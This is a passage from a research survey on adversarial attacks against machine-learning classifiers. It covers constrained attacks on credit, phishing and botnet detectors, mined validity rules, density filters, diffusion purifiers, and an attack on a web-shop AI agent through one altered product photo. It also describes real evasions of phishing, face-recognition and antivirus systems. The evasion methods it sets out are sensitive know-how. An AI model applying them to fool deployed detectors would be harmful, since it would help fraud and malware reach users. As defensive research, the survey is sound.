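| Credit, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| Credit, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% | 95.2% | 56.2% |
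| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 91.8% |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Botnets, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The rules appeared to protect the RLN credit network completely, but they gave no protection once the attack took them into account. The phishing data have only inequalities and conditions as rules, such as that a hostname can't be longer than the whole address. Many changes to an input don't break these rules, which may be why the attack that ignored them did so well against two of the phishing networks.

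The number of rules predicted robustness poorly. The botnet data have 360 rules, yet the attack hid every botnet record from one neural network and none from another. Some of the apparent robustness came from stopping the search early. After 100 generations, the RLN and VIME networks still detected 94.0% and 40.8% of botnet records. After 1,000 generations they detected none, although TabTransformer and STG remained robust.

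A validity rule that sets one feature by an equation gives little protection if the attacker recalculates that feature after each step. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, the first stage of the attack reduced the TabNet credit network's detection rate to 6.3% with this recalculation, but only to 30.4% without it. On phishing and hospital records, leaving it out made almost no difference.

Weaker attacks that follow the rules can make the rules look more protective than they are. In the 2024 experiments, an older attack called CPGD, which also uses penalties, left the RLN credit network's detection rate at 68.3%. The 2023 version of the work reported 1.9% for an attack of the same name on the same data and kind of network. The 2023 CPGD recalculated features after each step, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the newer attack cut detection to 5.3% even without recalculating.

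All these attacks could change a record by a total distance of at most 0.5. With a limit of 5, detection fell below 3% for all five phishing networks. But on credit data, the STG network detected 38.5% of bad loans when the limit was 1 and 48.9% when it was 5. A limit of 5 permits every change that a limit of 1 does, so the attack with the higher limit must have missed some altered records that would have evaded detection.

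### What hardening costs

Adversarial training protected some networks at little cost. The hardened RLN credit network detected 63% of bad loans under attack, up from none. The accuracy figures in *TabularBench* imply that it wrongly flagged about 39% of good loans, compared with 37% before. (Both figures are high because loan defaults are hard to predict from these data.)

The TabNet phishing network's improvement from 11.0% to 91.8% was much less useful. Judging from its overall accuracy, hardening raised the share of legitimate addresses it flagged from about 4% to 59%. Like a filter that rejects most inputs, a network that flags most addresses is hard to evade because it lets few through. The STG phishing network's false alarms rose less, from about 9% to 22%. On the botnet data, TabNet detected almost no botnets after hardening.

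In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues found that training networks on adversarial examples that ignored the validity rules still made them more robust to attacks that obeyed the rules. They recommend this approach because such examples take fewer resources to produce.

This kind of training may also explain an odd result on the phishing data. Before hardening, the RLN network detected 90.1% of phishing addresses under the rule-blind attack and 10.8% under the rule-abiding one. After hardening, it detected 56.6% and 56.2%. At first, the changes that pushed the network fastest toward a wrong label may have broken the validity rules. Once training had stopped those changes from working, even the rule-blind attack may have found changes that happened to be valid.

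### Adding the limits one at a time

Writing down the rules takes expert knowledge, and an attacker may not have it. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, therefore extract relations from the data automatically. Their program looks for combinations of conditions that almost never hold together for two records $x$ and $x'$, such as

$$\neg\big(x_1 = x'_1 \;\wedge\; x_2\neq x'_2\big)$$

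In a bank's marketing data, for example, $x_1$ could be the number of times the bank had contacted a client before the current campaign, and $x_2$ the outcome of the previous campaign. The formula then forbids two clients with the same number of contacts from having different outcomes. Some pairs of clients break this rule, but the program tolerates violations in up to 1% of cases. CaFA then fixes $x'$ as a suitable training record. If $x'$ is a client whom the bank had never contacted and whose outcome is "unknown", the formula becomes the sensible rule that a client without earlier contacts can't have a known outcome. The researchers kept the 5,000 rules that ranked highest for brevity, support in the data and few violations.

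The attack changes the record so that the classifier mislabels it. It moves each numeric feature by at most 1/30 of that feature's range, rounds features that must be whole numbers, and replaces one category with another. An optional step repeats the attack, each time freezing the feature that matters least, so that fewer features change.

The altered record may still break some mined rules, so CaFA passes it to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver changes as few of the record's features as possible, and at most half. It doesn't use the classifier, so the classifier may label the repaired record correctly again.

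Ben-Tov and colleagues ran several versions of the attack on the same networks, so we can compare the limits step by step. The first four rows of the table show success rates. Where the researchers tried the attack with and without the extra step, the table gives the better result.

| Limits on the attack | Phishing | Bank marketing | Census incomes (Adult) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
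| Ranges, data types and small changes | 99.8% | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| Also mined relations, unknown to the attacker | 47.4% | 16.0% | 20.4% |
| Also mined relations, known to the attacker | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| **Honest records that break a mined relation** | 4.6% | 11.7% | 15.3% |

Enforcing ranges and data types made almost no difference to attack success on the phishing data. Success dropped on the other two datasets, but this may be due to the cap of 1/30 on each numerical change, which applied at the same step. The mined relations reduced success much more, but a filter based on them would also reject between one in 22 and one in 7 honest records.

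The success rates also appear to include records that the network misclassified before any attack. These made up about 11% of the bank data, so the attack may account for as little as 17 percentage points of the 28.4% success rate on that data.

Attackers who didn't know the relations kept 56% to 71% of their success. They did best when they changed few features, presumably because each change risks breaking another relation. With the extra step, successful attacks without the rules changed two or three features on average, and those that obeyed the rules changed about one more. A loan applicant, for example, might need documents to support one more false answer.

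### How strict the mined rules were

On the bank data, the researchers also varied the number of rules. To test how many violations each set would catch, they altered genuine records to break four relations that experts had identified, such as that a student must be single and no older than 35.

| Mined rules | Honest records rejected | Deliberately broken records caught | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
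| 100 | 0.9% | 7.1% | about 78% |
| 5,000 | 11.7% | 75.1% | about 30% |
| 3.5 million | 85.6% | 100% | not reported |

This is the most direct evidence on how strict such limits must be. The smallest set of limits had little effect on either honest clients or the attack. The middle set stopped most attacks, but few banks would accept its effect on honest clients. The largest set would have turned away six in seven honest clients.

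Well-chosen rules can reject fewer honest clients. Each of the four expert rules holds for at least 99.8% of the bank's records. The 5,000 mined rules are less exact. One honest client in nine breaks them, so they act partly as a density limit, rejecting some records only for being unusual. Some of the attacks that failed against these rules may therefore be possible in practice. The rules also missed a quarter of the deliberately broken records, so some of the successful attacks may be impossible.

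In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues used an earlier rule-mining method and found that attacks obeying the mined rules succeeded on 60% of phishing records. They concluded that the rules made classifiers much more robust. Using the same mining method, Ben-Tov and colleagues raised the success rate to 87.6% with their own attack. On the bank data, the rules from this method caught only 7.9% of the deliberately broken records, about as few as the smallest rule set in the table.

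Ben-Tov and colleagues also checked whether anyone could build the altered phishing pages. They took 11 real phishing sites, ran the attack on each site's features and then edited the address and page code by hand to match the result. Up to six of the 11 evaded the detector. For one of them, they made the address one character longer, used one digit fewer and put an email command in a part of the code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked.

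The mined relations didn't help in this test, since the version of the attack that changed few features and ignored the relations did as well as the full one. The mining had missed some subtle relations between different kinds of link, so the solver sometimes produced records that no page could match.

### Valid records that are still improbable

A record can satisfy every rule and still be very unusual, like the earlier application whose instalments exceed the applicant's income. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, only 11 considered whether altered records looked plausible, and only six considered whether the true class stayed the same. According to the review, Kireev and colleagues argue that requiring plausibility needlessly restricts which changes a tester considers, and that any feasible attack that gets the attacker what she wants is a threat. That is reasonable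 unless the system checks for unusual inputs, as one with a density filter does.

The tests of Constrained Adaptive Attack and CaFA limit how far a record moves from the original, but they don't measure how many altered records would pass a density filter. Even a small move can take a record into a region with few real records. Conversely, the outlier test that He and colleagues used can accept a record that breaks a rule, such as one with the wrong instalment. An attack against both checks is easy to design, however, because an attacker could add the density term from Biggio and colleagues' attack to the penalties for broken rules. She would then have fewer records to choose from, but any that passed both checks would look valid and ordinary.

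These experiments attacked neural networks trained separately on each dataset. They did not cover pretrained models for tables, such as TabPFN, or tree ensembles, which combine many simple decision trees. In *TabularBench*, XGBoost, a tree ensemble, ranked unaltered records by risk about as well as the networks did. A tree ensemble's score changes in jumps, so an attack that follows the score's slope can't work directly. The genetic search needs only the classifier's scores, so it can run on tree ensembles too. On its own, it cut the RLN credit network's detection rate to 0.8%.

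The search also requires about 10,000 classifier scores per record, so someone attacking a bank would have to run it on a copy of the bank's classifier, and the result might not fool the original.

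## Tests of defences that reject or correct unusual inputs

Real attackers have to keep their inputs close to the data only if the system enforces this, with an input filter or purification. A filter can only accept or reject an input. Purification uses a model of the data to replace every input with a nearby one before the classifier labels it. This can leave an attack intact or change a legitimate input into one the classifier mislabels.

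### Early filters and what they rejected

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed a density filter for images. It measures density in a network's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. Let $h(x)$ be the values in that layer for an image $x$, and let $X_t$ be the training images of the class $t$ that the network assigns to $x$. The filter rejects $x$ if

$$\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) < \tau$$

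Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this filter and nine other detectors. Some of their simulated attackers didn't know that a detector existed, some knew how the defender had trained it, and some knew every parameter.

On CIFAR-10, the density filter failed even against attackers who didn't know about it. In 80% of cases, the altered image had a higher density than the original, probably because the attack had pushed it towards the middle of another class in the hidden layer, where training images are common. On handwritten digits, the filter did catch unaware attackers. Attackers who knew about it could still evade it, but the average length of their changes rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is enough for people to start noticing. These attackers did just as well when they had only a separate 5% of the data for estimating the density.

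Another detector seemed to work on digits because the border pixels of genuine digits are almost always black and the attack made them slightly grey. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the border unchanged, and Carlini and Wagner found no comparable difference in CIFAR-10 photographs.

Attackers with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. Five made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images.

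Many of the filters also rejected a large share of images that no attacker had altered. The table shows results for a strong attack by someone unaware of the detector.

| What the detector examines | Images | Attacks detected | Honest images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, using a network trained on altered images | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% |
| A hidden layer, using a second network | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% |
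| Main directions of variation in a hidden layer | Digits | 62% | 37% |
| Main directions of variation in a hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% |

Rejecting 40% of all inputs at random would also catch 40% of attacks, so the last detector was only 16 points better than chance. The second detector had caught 99% of simpler attacks. If attacks were as rare as the botnet records in the earlier example (740 in 100,000), it would stop about 600 of them and reject nearly 27,800 legitimate inputs.

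### Why stronger tests lowered the scores

Early purifiers used several kinds of generative model. MagNet, as described in *ManiGen* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2020), rejected inputs with large alterations, then used an autoencoder to rebuild the rest and remove small alterations. PixelDefend used a model that estimates an image's probability pixel by pixel, and moved each input towards a more probable image nearby. Defense-GAN searched the images its generator could produce for the one closest to the input, and classified that image instead.

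A purifier can make the slope of the classifier's loss useless to an attacker without removing any errors. If the purifier rounds numbers, the slope may not exist. If it adds random noise, the slope changes each time it is computed. If it runs a network many times in a row, the slope may shrink almost to zero or become enormous. An attack that relies on the slope then fails, even if a misclassified input is nearby.

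*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven depended on hiding the slope from attackers. Attacks that used approximate or averaged slopes defeated six of these completely and one in part. Under attack, PixelDefend alone classified 9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255). Adversarial training, which does not hide the slope, achieved 47% under the same limit.

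A test suggests that a defence is hiding the slope if an attacker with full access does worse than one without, or if an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails. In either case, the attack is probably too weak. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack was too weak against a detector that measures how much a network's answers vary when parts of it are randomly switched off. The attack left 60% of altered images detectable, and they traced the failure to how they had written its objective.

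One successful attack refutes a defence, but an attack may fail only because the tester chose the wrong one. A tester who reports that a defence works is therefore also claiming to have searched thoroughly for attacks, which is harder to establish.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting altered images is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a system labels a genuine image $x$ correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes to $x$ of up to $\epsilon/2$.

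The new classifier copies the system's label whenever the system gives one. If the system rejects an input $\hat x$, the new classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an input $x'$ that the system accepts, and uses the system's label for $x'$. If $\hat x$ was made by altering $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search always succeeds, because the system accepts $x$. By the same argument as for projection onto the manifold, any $x'$ it finds is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the system labels $x'$ correctly.

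The search would usually take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that progress on robust classifiers seems to be limited by data rather than computing power, so claiming to detect attacks at distance $\epsilon$ should be as surprising as claiming to classify them correctly at $\epsilon/2$. He applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

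For changes of length up to 4, one CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks while rejecting at most 20% of unaltered images. Adding these errors to the classifier's own 5% error rate leaves at least 56% of images safe. For changes up to half that length, the best classifier classified only 10% of images correctly under attack. Most of the 12 results came from tests against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke some of the detectors.

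The two tasks also match closely when robustness is measured by mathematical guarantees instead of attacks. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The best detector with a guarantee reached 37% for changes up to twice as large.

A robust classifier can also be turned into a filter that rejects any input whose predicted label could change if the input were altered by up to $\epsilon/2$. This filter works against changes of up to $\epsilon$, but it rejects unaltered inputs near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison correctly labelled 79% of images when each pixel could change by up to 4/255. The corresponding filter would protect against changes of up to 8/255, but would correctly label only about 79% of unaltered images and reject or mislabel the rest.

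Filters can still be useful despite the equivalence. A bank that checks the monthly instalment against the formula stops every attack that alters only the instalment. A classifier that ignores the stated instalment and calculates its own gets the same protection, as expected from the theorem. The bank's filter works because the bank knows the rule exactly. For photographs, a designer who could specify which altered images to reject would already know most of what is needed to build a robust classifier.

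### How diffusion purification works

The leading purifiers since 2022 have used diffusion models, which are generative models that learn to remove noise from images. Nie and colleagues introduced the method with a purifier called DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the input in many small steps. After $t$ steps, the input $x_0$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

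where $\varepsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. Suppose $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9 and pixels run from −1 to 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest pixel change an attacker can make with a budget of 8/255. It drowns out much of the alteration, while the main shapes in the image remain visible.

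The model then removes the noise one step at a time. At each step, a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current image, and the purifier subtracts part of it:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much noise the corresponding forward step added, and $\sigma_t z_t$ is a little fresh noise. The estimated noise points roughly opposite to $\nabla\log p(x_t)$, so subtracting it moves the image towards denser regions of the data. After the last step, the classifier labels the result.

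DiffPure's first evaluation reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned how that evaluation calculated the slope, recommended attacks that use the exact slope through the whole purifier, and estimated the accuracy at 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) ran a longer attack on 512 images, averaging over many random draws, and found 45.83% accuracy under attack and 90.49% on unaltered images. Lengthening the attack further made no difference.

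*DiffAttack* (2023) explains why the standard tests had failed. Calculating the slope through the purifier's dozens of steps takes a great deal of memory, the slope can vanish or explode along the way, and the purifier's randomness makes it unreliable. The same problems had misled testers in 2018.

### Compression, randomness and geometry

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested how much protection a purifier like DiffPure still gives when an attacker can account for its randomness. They attacked it first with new random noise each time, then with the same noise in the attack and the test.

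| Images | Largest change per pixel | Unaltered images, noise fixed | Under attack, noise varies | Under attack, noise fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 85.8% | 71.9% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 68.5% | 63.7% | 29.5% |

Randomness accounted for about two-thirds of the apparent protection on CIFAR-10. Averaging the attack over many draws, the usual remedy, lowered accuracy only to 59.3%. Another group that fixed the noise found even less protection, 16.8%.

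The 23.7% figure measures how much protection the purification itself provides. It is not a forecast of how such a system would perform, because a real attacker cannot normally predict the purifier's random numbers. The randomness helps most when an attacker gets a single attempt. If an altered image gets through on 20% of random draws, for example, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

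The remaining protection comes from compression. With the noise fixed, the purifier sends images that are close together to outputs that are even closer together. For a small change $\eta$ to an image $x_0$, Yuezhang and Wei define the compression rate of a purifier $f$ as

$$\frac{\lVert f(x_0+\eta)-f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert\eta\rVert}$$

A rate of 0.2 means that a fifth of the change survives. More noise steps gave stronger compression and more robustness on CIFAR-10.

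| Noise steps | Compression rate | Accuracy under attack, noise fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

They could also predict robustness without attacking the purifier, using its compression rate and the size of the changes that fool the classifier alone. For 100 steps, they predicted 26.0%. For a version that removes noise without first adding any, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9% under attack. That version was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, so a purifier that compresses more does not always lose more accuracy.

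The third part of their explanation is the geometry of the classifier's errors. In their model, the changes to an image that fool the classifier form a cone around one direction, so a change succeeds only if enough of it points that way. This direction differs for each random draw of the purifier. Attacks made for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best direction to 0.17. A better-aligned attack should therefore succeed more often.

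In the same experiments, purification increased the distance between attacked images and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64, which contradicts the usual account that it restores the original image. The purifier replaces the attacker's small, carefully chosen change with a larger random one that usually doesn't cause a misclassification.

Compression is much weaker along the manifold. Yuezhang and Wei show this for data in a bell curve, where each step of size $h$ up the slope of the log density multiplies a deviation by

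$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

in a direction with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the manifold and 0.1 off it, and $h$ is 0.005. After ten steps, 95% of an on-manifold change remains but only 0.1% of an off-manifold one. Their measurements on diffusion models showed a similar pattern. So purification does roughly what a manifold limit is supposed to do, and it leaves the on-manifold errors in place.

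### How much purification is too much

Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the image. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate the problem with data that form two clusters, around 1 and −1. A little noise leaves a point near its own cluster, and the model moves it back. With a lot of noise, the point may drift far enough for the model to move it to the other cluster. The output is then typical of the data but belongs to the wrong class, even if nobody attacked the input.

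Purification makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, which limits how strong a purifier can be. With 100 noise steps, the classifier was right on only 86% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images after Yuezhang and Wei's purifier processed them, whereas Athalye and colleagues trained an ordinary network to 95% accuracy. The loss grows substantially at higher noise levels.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how the purifier handles the input. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, placed purifiers in front of an agent, a model that makes decisions from web pages and photographs. When the agent had to read text in photographs, a purifier that first shrank every image to 256 × 256 pixels reduced accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. The loss was 4.0 points when the same purifier worked on overlapping tiles at full resolution and the agent took a majority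 vote over 20 purified copies. In a simulated web shop, where the agent chose between product photos, the loss with the tiled version was 3.0 points.

### Whether realistic reconstructions are harder to attack

The best recent evidence that staying close to the data protects a classifier comes from image compression. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used compression programs as purifiers. Each program reduces an image to a short code and rebuilds it, which discards fine detail and perhaps the attack. Some programs are designed only to keep the rebuilt image close to the original. Others are also trained for realism, meaning that their outputs as a group should have the same distribution as natural images. A realistic program fills in missing detail with something plausible, such as the texture of leaves.

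One program, CRDR, has a setting for realism, so the researchers could vary realism within a single network. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with full knowledge of the program and the classifier, using 400 steps per image.

| Largest change per pixel | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| 4/255 | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| 8/255 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
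| 16/255 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Part of the advantage comes from better accuracy on unaltered images, because the classifier makes more mistakes on unrealistic reconstructions even without an attack. Realism still helped after allowing for this. Under attacks of size 4/255, the classifier kept 31% of its original accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism. At 8/255, it kept 10% and 3%, respectively.

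The researchers checked whether realism was merely hiding the gradient that attacks follow. The gradient was clearly hidden in a program called Hyperprior, where accuracy stayed near 79% whether the direct attack used the real gradient or random numbers. An attack through a substitute network reduced accuracy to 1% at 4/255. CRDR did not show this pattern. The direct attack worked better than the substitute attack at 4/255 and 8/255, and the loss was about equally uneven at both realism settings. HiFiC, a realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, kept 11.8% accuracy at 4/255 under the most effective attack.

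So realism probably makes attacks harder, but the protection is small and nearly disappears at 16/255. It also lowers accuracy. With Hyperprior, the classifier was right on 79% of unaltered photographs, 17 points more than with the realistic version of CRDR. When the researchers put CRDR in front of 11 of the most robust classifiers available, all 11 became less accurate.

Measured accuracy also depends on the number of attack steps. At 4/255, realistic CRDR kept 36.1% accuracy after ten steps, which looks similar to adversarial training and diffusion purifiers in the paper's ten-step comparison. Its accuracy fell to 20.8% after 100 steps and 19.2% after 400. The diffusion figures may also be too high because they come from ten-step attacks.

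Räber and colleagues suggest that perfect realism would be an ideal defence, because it would place every reconstruction on the manifold. But realism alone can't guarantee protection, because the reconstruction must also keep the true class and the classifier must label it correctly. For example, if dogs and cats were equally common, a program that turned every dog into a convincing cat and every cat into a convincing dog could produce perfectly realistic outputs while changing the class of every input.

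### Purifiers in 2026

Three papers from 2026 give very different impressions of how well purifiers work. Nguyen and colleagues added much more noise than earlier purifiers did. To keep the image's content, they steered the result into a ring around the input, far enough away to remove the attack but close enough to keep the class. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built attacks against one publicly available purifier and tested them on eight others, including simple filters, a compression program and diffusion purifiers. Lin and colleagues altered one product photo in their web shop to make the agent choose the wrong product.

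All three limit the largest change to any pixel, known as the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but they make different assumptions about the attacker.

| Study | What the attacker knows | Largest change per pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, January | Classifier and purifier | 4/255 | 44.2% of ImageNet photographs classified correctly |
| Wang and colleagues, July | Classifier and a different purifier | 4/255 | Attacks succeed on 80.4% of images on average |
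| Lin and colleagues, November | The agent's model, but not that there is a purifier | 64/255, on one photo | Correct product on 85.0% of pages |

The first result was a record for ImageNet, two points above the previous best. The purifier takes about one second per image instead of 47. The test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that *DiffAttack* had found ineffective against diffusion purifiers. The new purifier takes far fewer steps, which makes it practical to calculate the full slope, but it also adds more randomness. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the extra noise plays "an important role in deceiving white-box attacks", meaning attacks with full knowledge of the defence. Testing the purifier with the noise fixed, as Yuezhang and Wei did with older purifiers, would separate this effect from real compression.

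The July result suggests that defenders should not rely on keeping a purifier secret. The attackers had no access to the purifiers they were trying to fool, not even to submit test images, yet they succeeded four times out of five on average. They knew the classifier, which was the same in every test, but this can't fully explain their success, because attacks made on weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. The result also supports Yuezhang and Wei's prediction that better-aligned attacks would overcome the randomness. But the average includes simple filters that are easy to defeat, and the January purifier was not among the eight tested.

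The web-shop attack was far more visible, though people could still recognise the products. With no defence, one group of attacks fooled the agent on 37 of 60 pages. The diffusion purifier lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 3.0 points and kept the agent right on 85% of attacked pages. Among simple measures that lowered accuracy by the same amount, such as mild JPEG compression or added noise, the best kept the agent right on 40%. Very strong JPEG compression reached 68% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 7.5 points. This is good evidence that purification stops attackers who haven't prepared for it.

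Attackers can weaken these defences considerably by preparing for them. In an earlier study that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG compression cut the success rate of attacks on a similar agent from 93.3% to 21.6%, but when the attackers took the compression into account, they succeeded 53.3% of the time. In the text-reading task, attackers didn't need to know the exact compression setting. Preparing for a range of settings that included it lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 58.5%.

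### Inputs made by a generative model

Every attack so far started from a real image and changed it slightly. An attacker can also use a generative model $G$ to create an image of class $y$ that the classifier $f$ labels as something else:

$$\{\,G(z,y) : f(G(z,y)) \neq y\,\}$$

Unrestricted adversarial examples don't have to stay within a fixed distance of any original input. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing purifiers offer little protection against them.

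A purifier looks for a nearby input that is plausible under its model of the data. If the attacker's image comes from the same kind of model, it is already plausible, so the purifier tends to change it little. An exact projection would return it unchanged. Adding and removing noise would change some details at random, but the misleading content would tend to remain because the model does not distinguish it from the rest of the picture. Attacks on tabular data that search an autoencoder's codes exploit the same weakness in outlier tests.

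The clearest figures are for Defense-GAN. Athalye and colleagues found that images from Defense-GAN's own generator could reduce accuracy on handwritten digits to 0% if the purifier worked exactly as intended. In practice, Defense-GAN classified 55% of attacked digits correctly because its search did not reliably return the generator's image, so a better search would have made the defence weaker against this attack.

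Attackers may not need the defender's model or access to the classifier's parameters. Liu and colleagues used their own autoencoder to find small changes to an image that greatly changed its reconstruction. These images fooled undefended classifiers 100% of the time. They were also more effective against defended classifiers than images from the standard Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the classifier's internal scores.

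Dai and colleagues propose blurring each input and then sharpening it with a diffusion model trained for that task. They argue that generated attacks, like ordinary ones, usually lie close to the decision boundary, so small pixel changes can restore the right label. This is often true of ordinary attacks. About 38% of AutoAttack's images stopped working when the researchers just rounded the pixels to whole numbers. But an attacker who expects the blurring can look for an image well past the boundary, as the attacker in the PDF experiments did. If the classifier confidently mislabels a whole region of realistic images, blurring and sharpening will usually produce another image from that region.

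## Evidence from deployed classifiers

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, with unlimited queries and no other defences. Evidence from classifiers in real use is scarcer, and comes from attacks by criminals, researchers' tests of commercial products and simulations on a firm's own data. A criminal's attack shows that somebody thought it worth the effort, while a researcher's test shows only that an attack can work. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, similarly grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized.

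### Attacks by criminals

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the logs of a security company that detects phishing pages by running several image classifiers on screenshots. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. It was unsure about 9,174 of the pages connected with the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, and sent these to human analysts. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these to find 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector.

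The phishers used simple tricks. They restyled the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and left the logo out on 13. Apruzzese and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had used a classifier's gradient, though they admit that only the attackers could confirm this.

A range limit would have caught none of these pages, because a blurred logo still consists of ordinary pixel values. A density check might have caught some of the blurred logos, but many harmless pages have no logo. It would also have flagged many other pages, because the 4,500 pages that the researchers set aside differed greatly from the training data for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as a company's new logo. There were 45 of these pages for every evasive one. The ratio for all traffic could be quite different, because any page that fooled the detector completely never reached the analysts.

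A phishing page also has to fool people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots to 470 participants, half of whom saw some of these real evasive pages. Participants recognised them as phishing more easily than they recognised ordinary phishing pages. Evading the detector therefore made the phishers' pages less convincing, and the phishers could not fix this just by copying the real site more closely, because the detector looks for copied logos and layouts. But pages with three of the four kinds of alteration that the researchers made themselves fooled people about as often as unaltered phishing pages did. All the participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they probably did better than people do in everyday life.

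Criminals have also attacked face recognition. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found over 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People trying to claim unemployment benefits wore masks or presented deepfakes, photographs or videos of somebody else. In a later case, a man wearing wigs got fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A MITRE fact sheet mentions losses of over $77 million at a foreign tax authority after attackers fooled its face recognition system.

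A density check might detect a mask, but it would probably accept a clear photograph of another person or a man in a convincing wig, because both look like ordinary pictures of faces. To stop these attacks, a system needs evidence that the person is really in front of the camera and that the documents are genuine.

Published cases of evasion remain rare. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of over 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no known concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. One explanation is the effort involved. In 2022 the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, argued that optimising an adversarial example is easy compared with building a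 tool that produces many different attacks. AI agents can now do much of that programming, so the older counts may be a poor guide to what attackers do today.

### Tests on commercial products

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security firm, found that an antivirus product made by Cylance strongly favoured files containing text associated with a particular game. The firm added such text to malicious files. According to its account, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the product then missed all of the top ten malware of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported success rate at about 85%, and the rate in Cylance's internal tests at 50%. According to NIST, the discovery did not lead to attacks in the wild.

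A range limit could easily have missed these files. The text came from a legitimate program, so limits wide enough to accept that program would also accept its text. A density check might have detected the more unusual combination of malware and that text. Cylance's patch, released three days after the disclosure, included a similar check for when certain features carried too much weight. But the patch also added protection against tampering and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, so its results would not show how much the weight check contributed. CERT expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough freedom to evade detection and advised customers to use other layers of protection as well.

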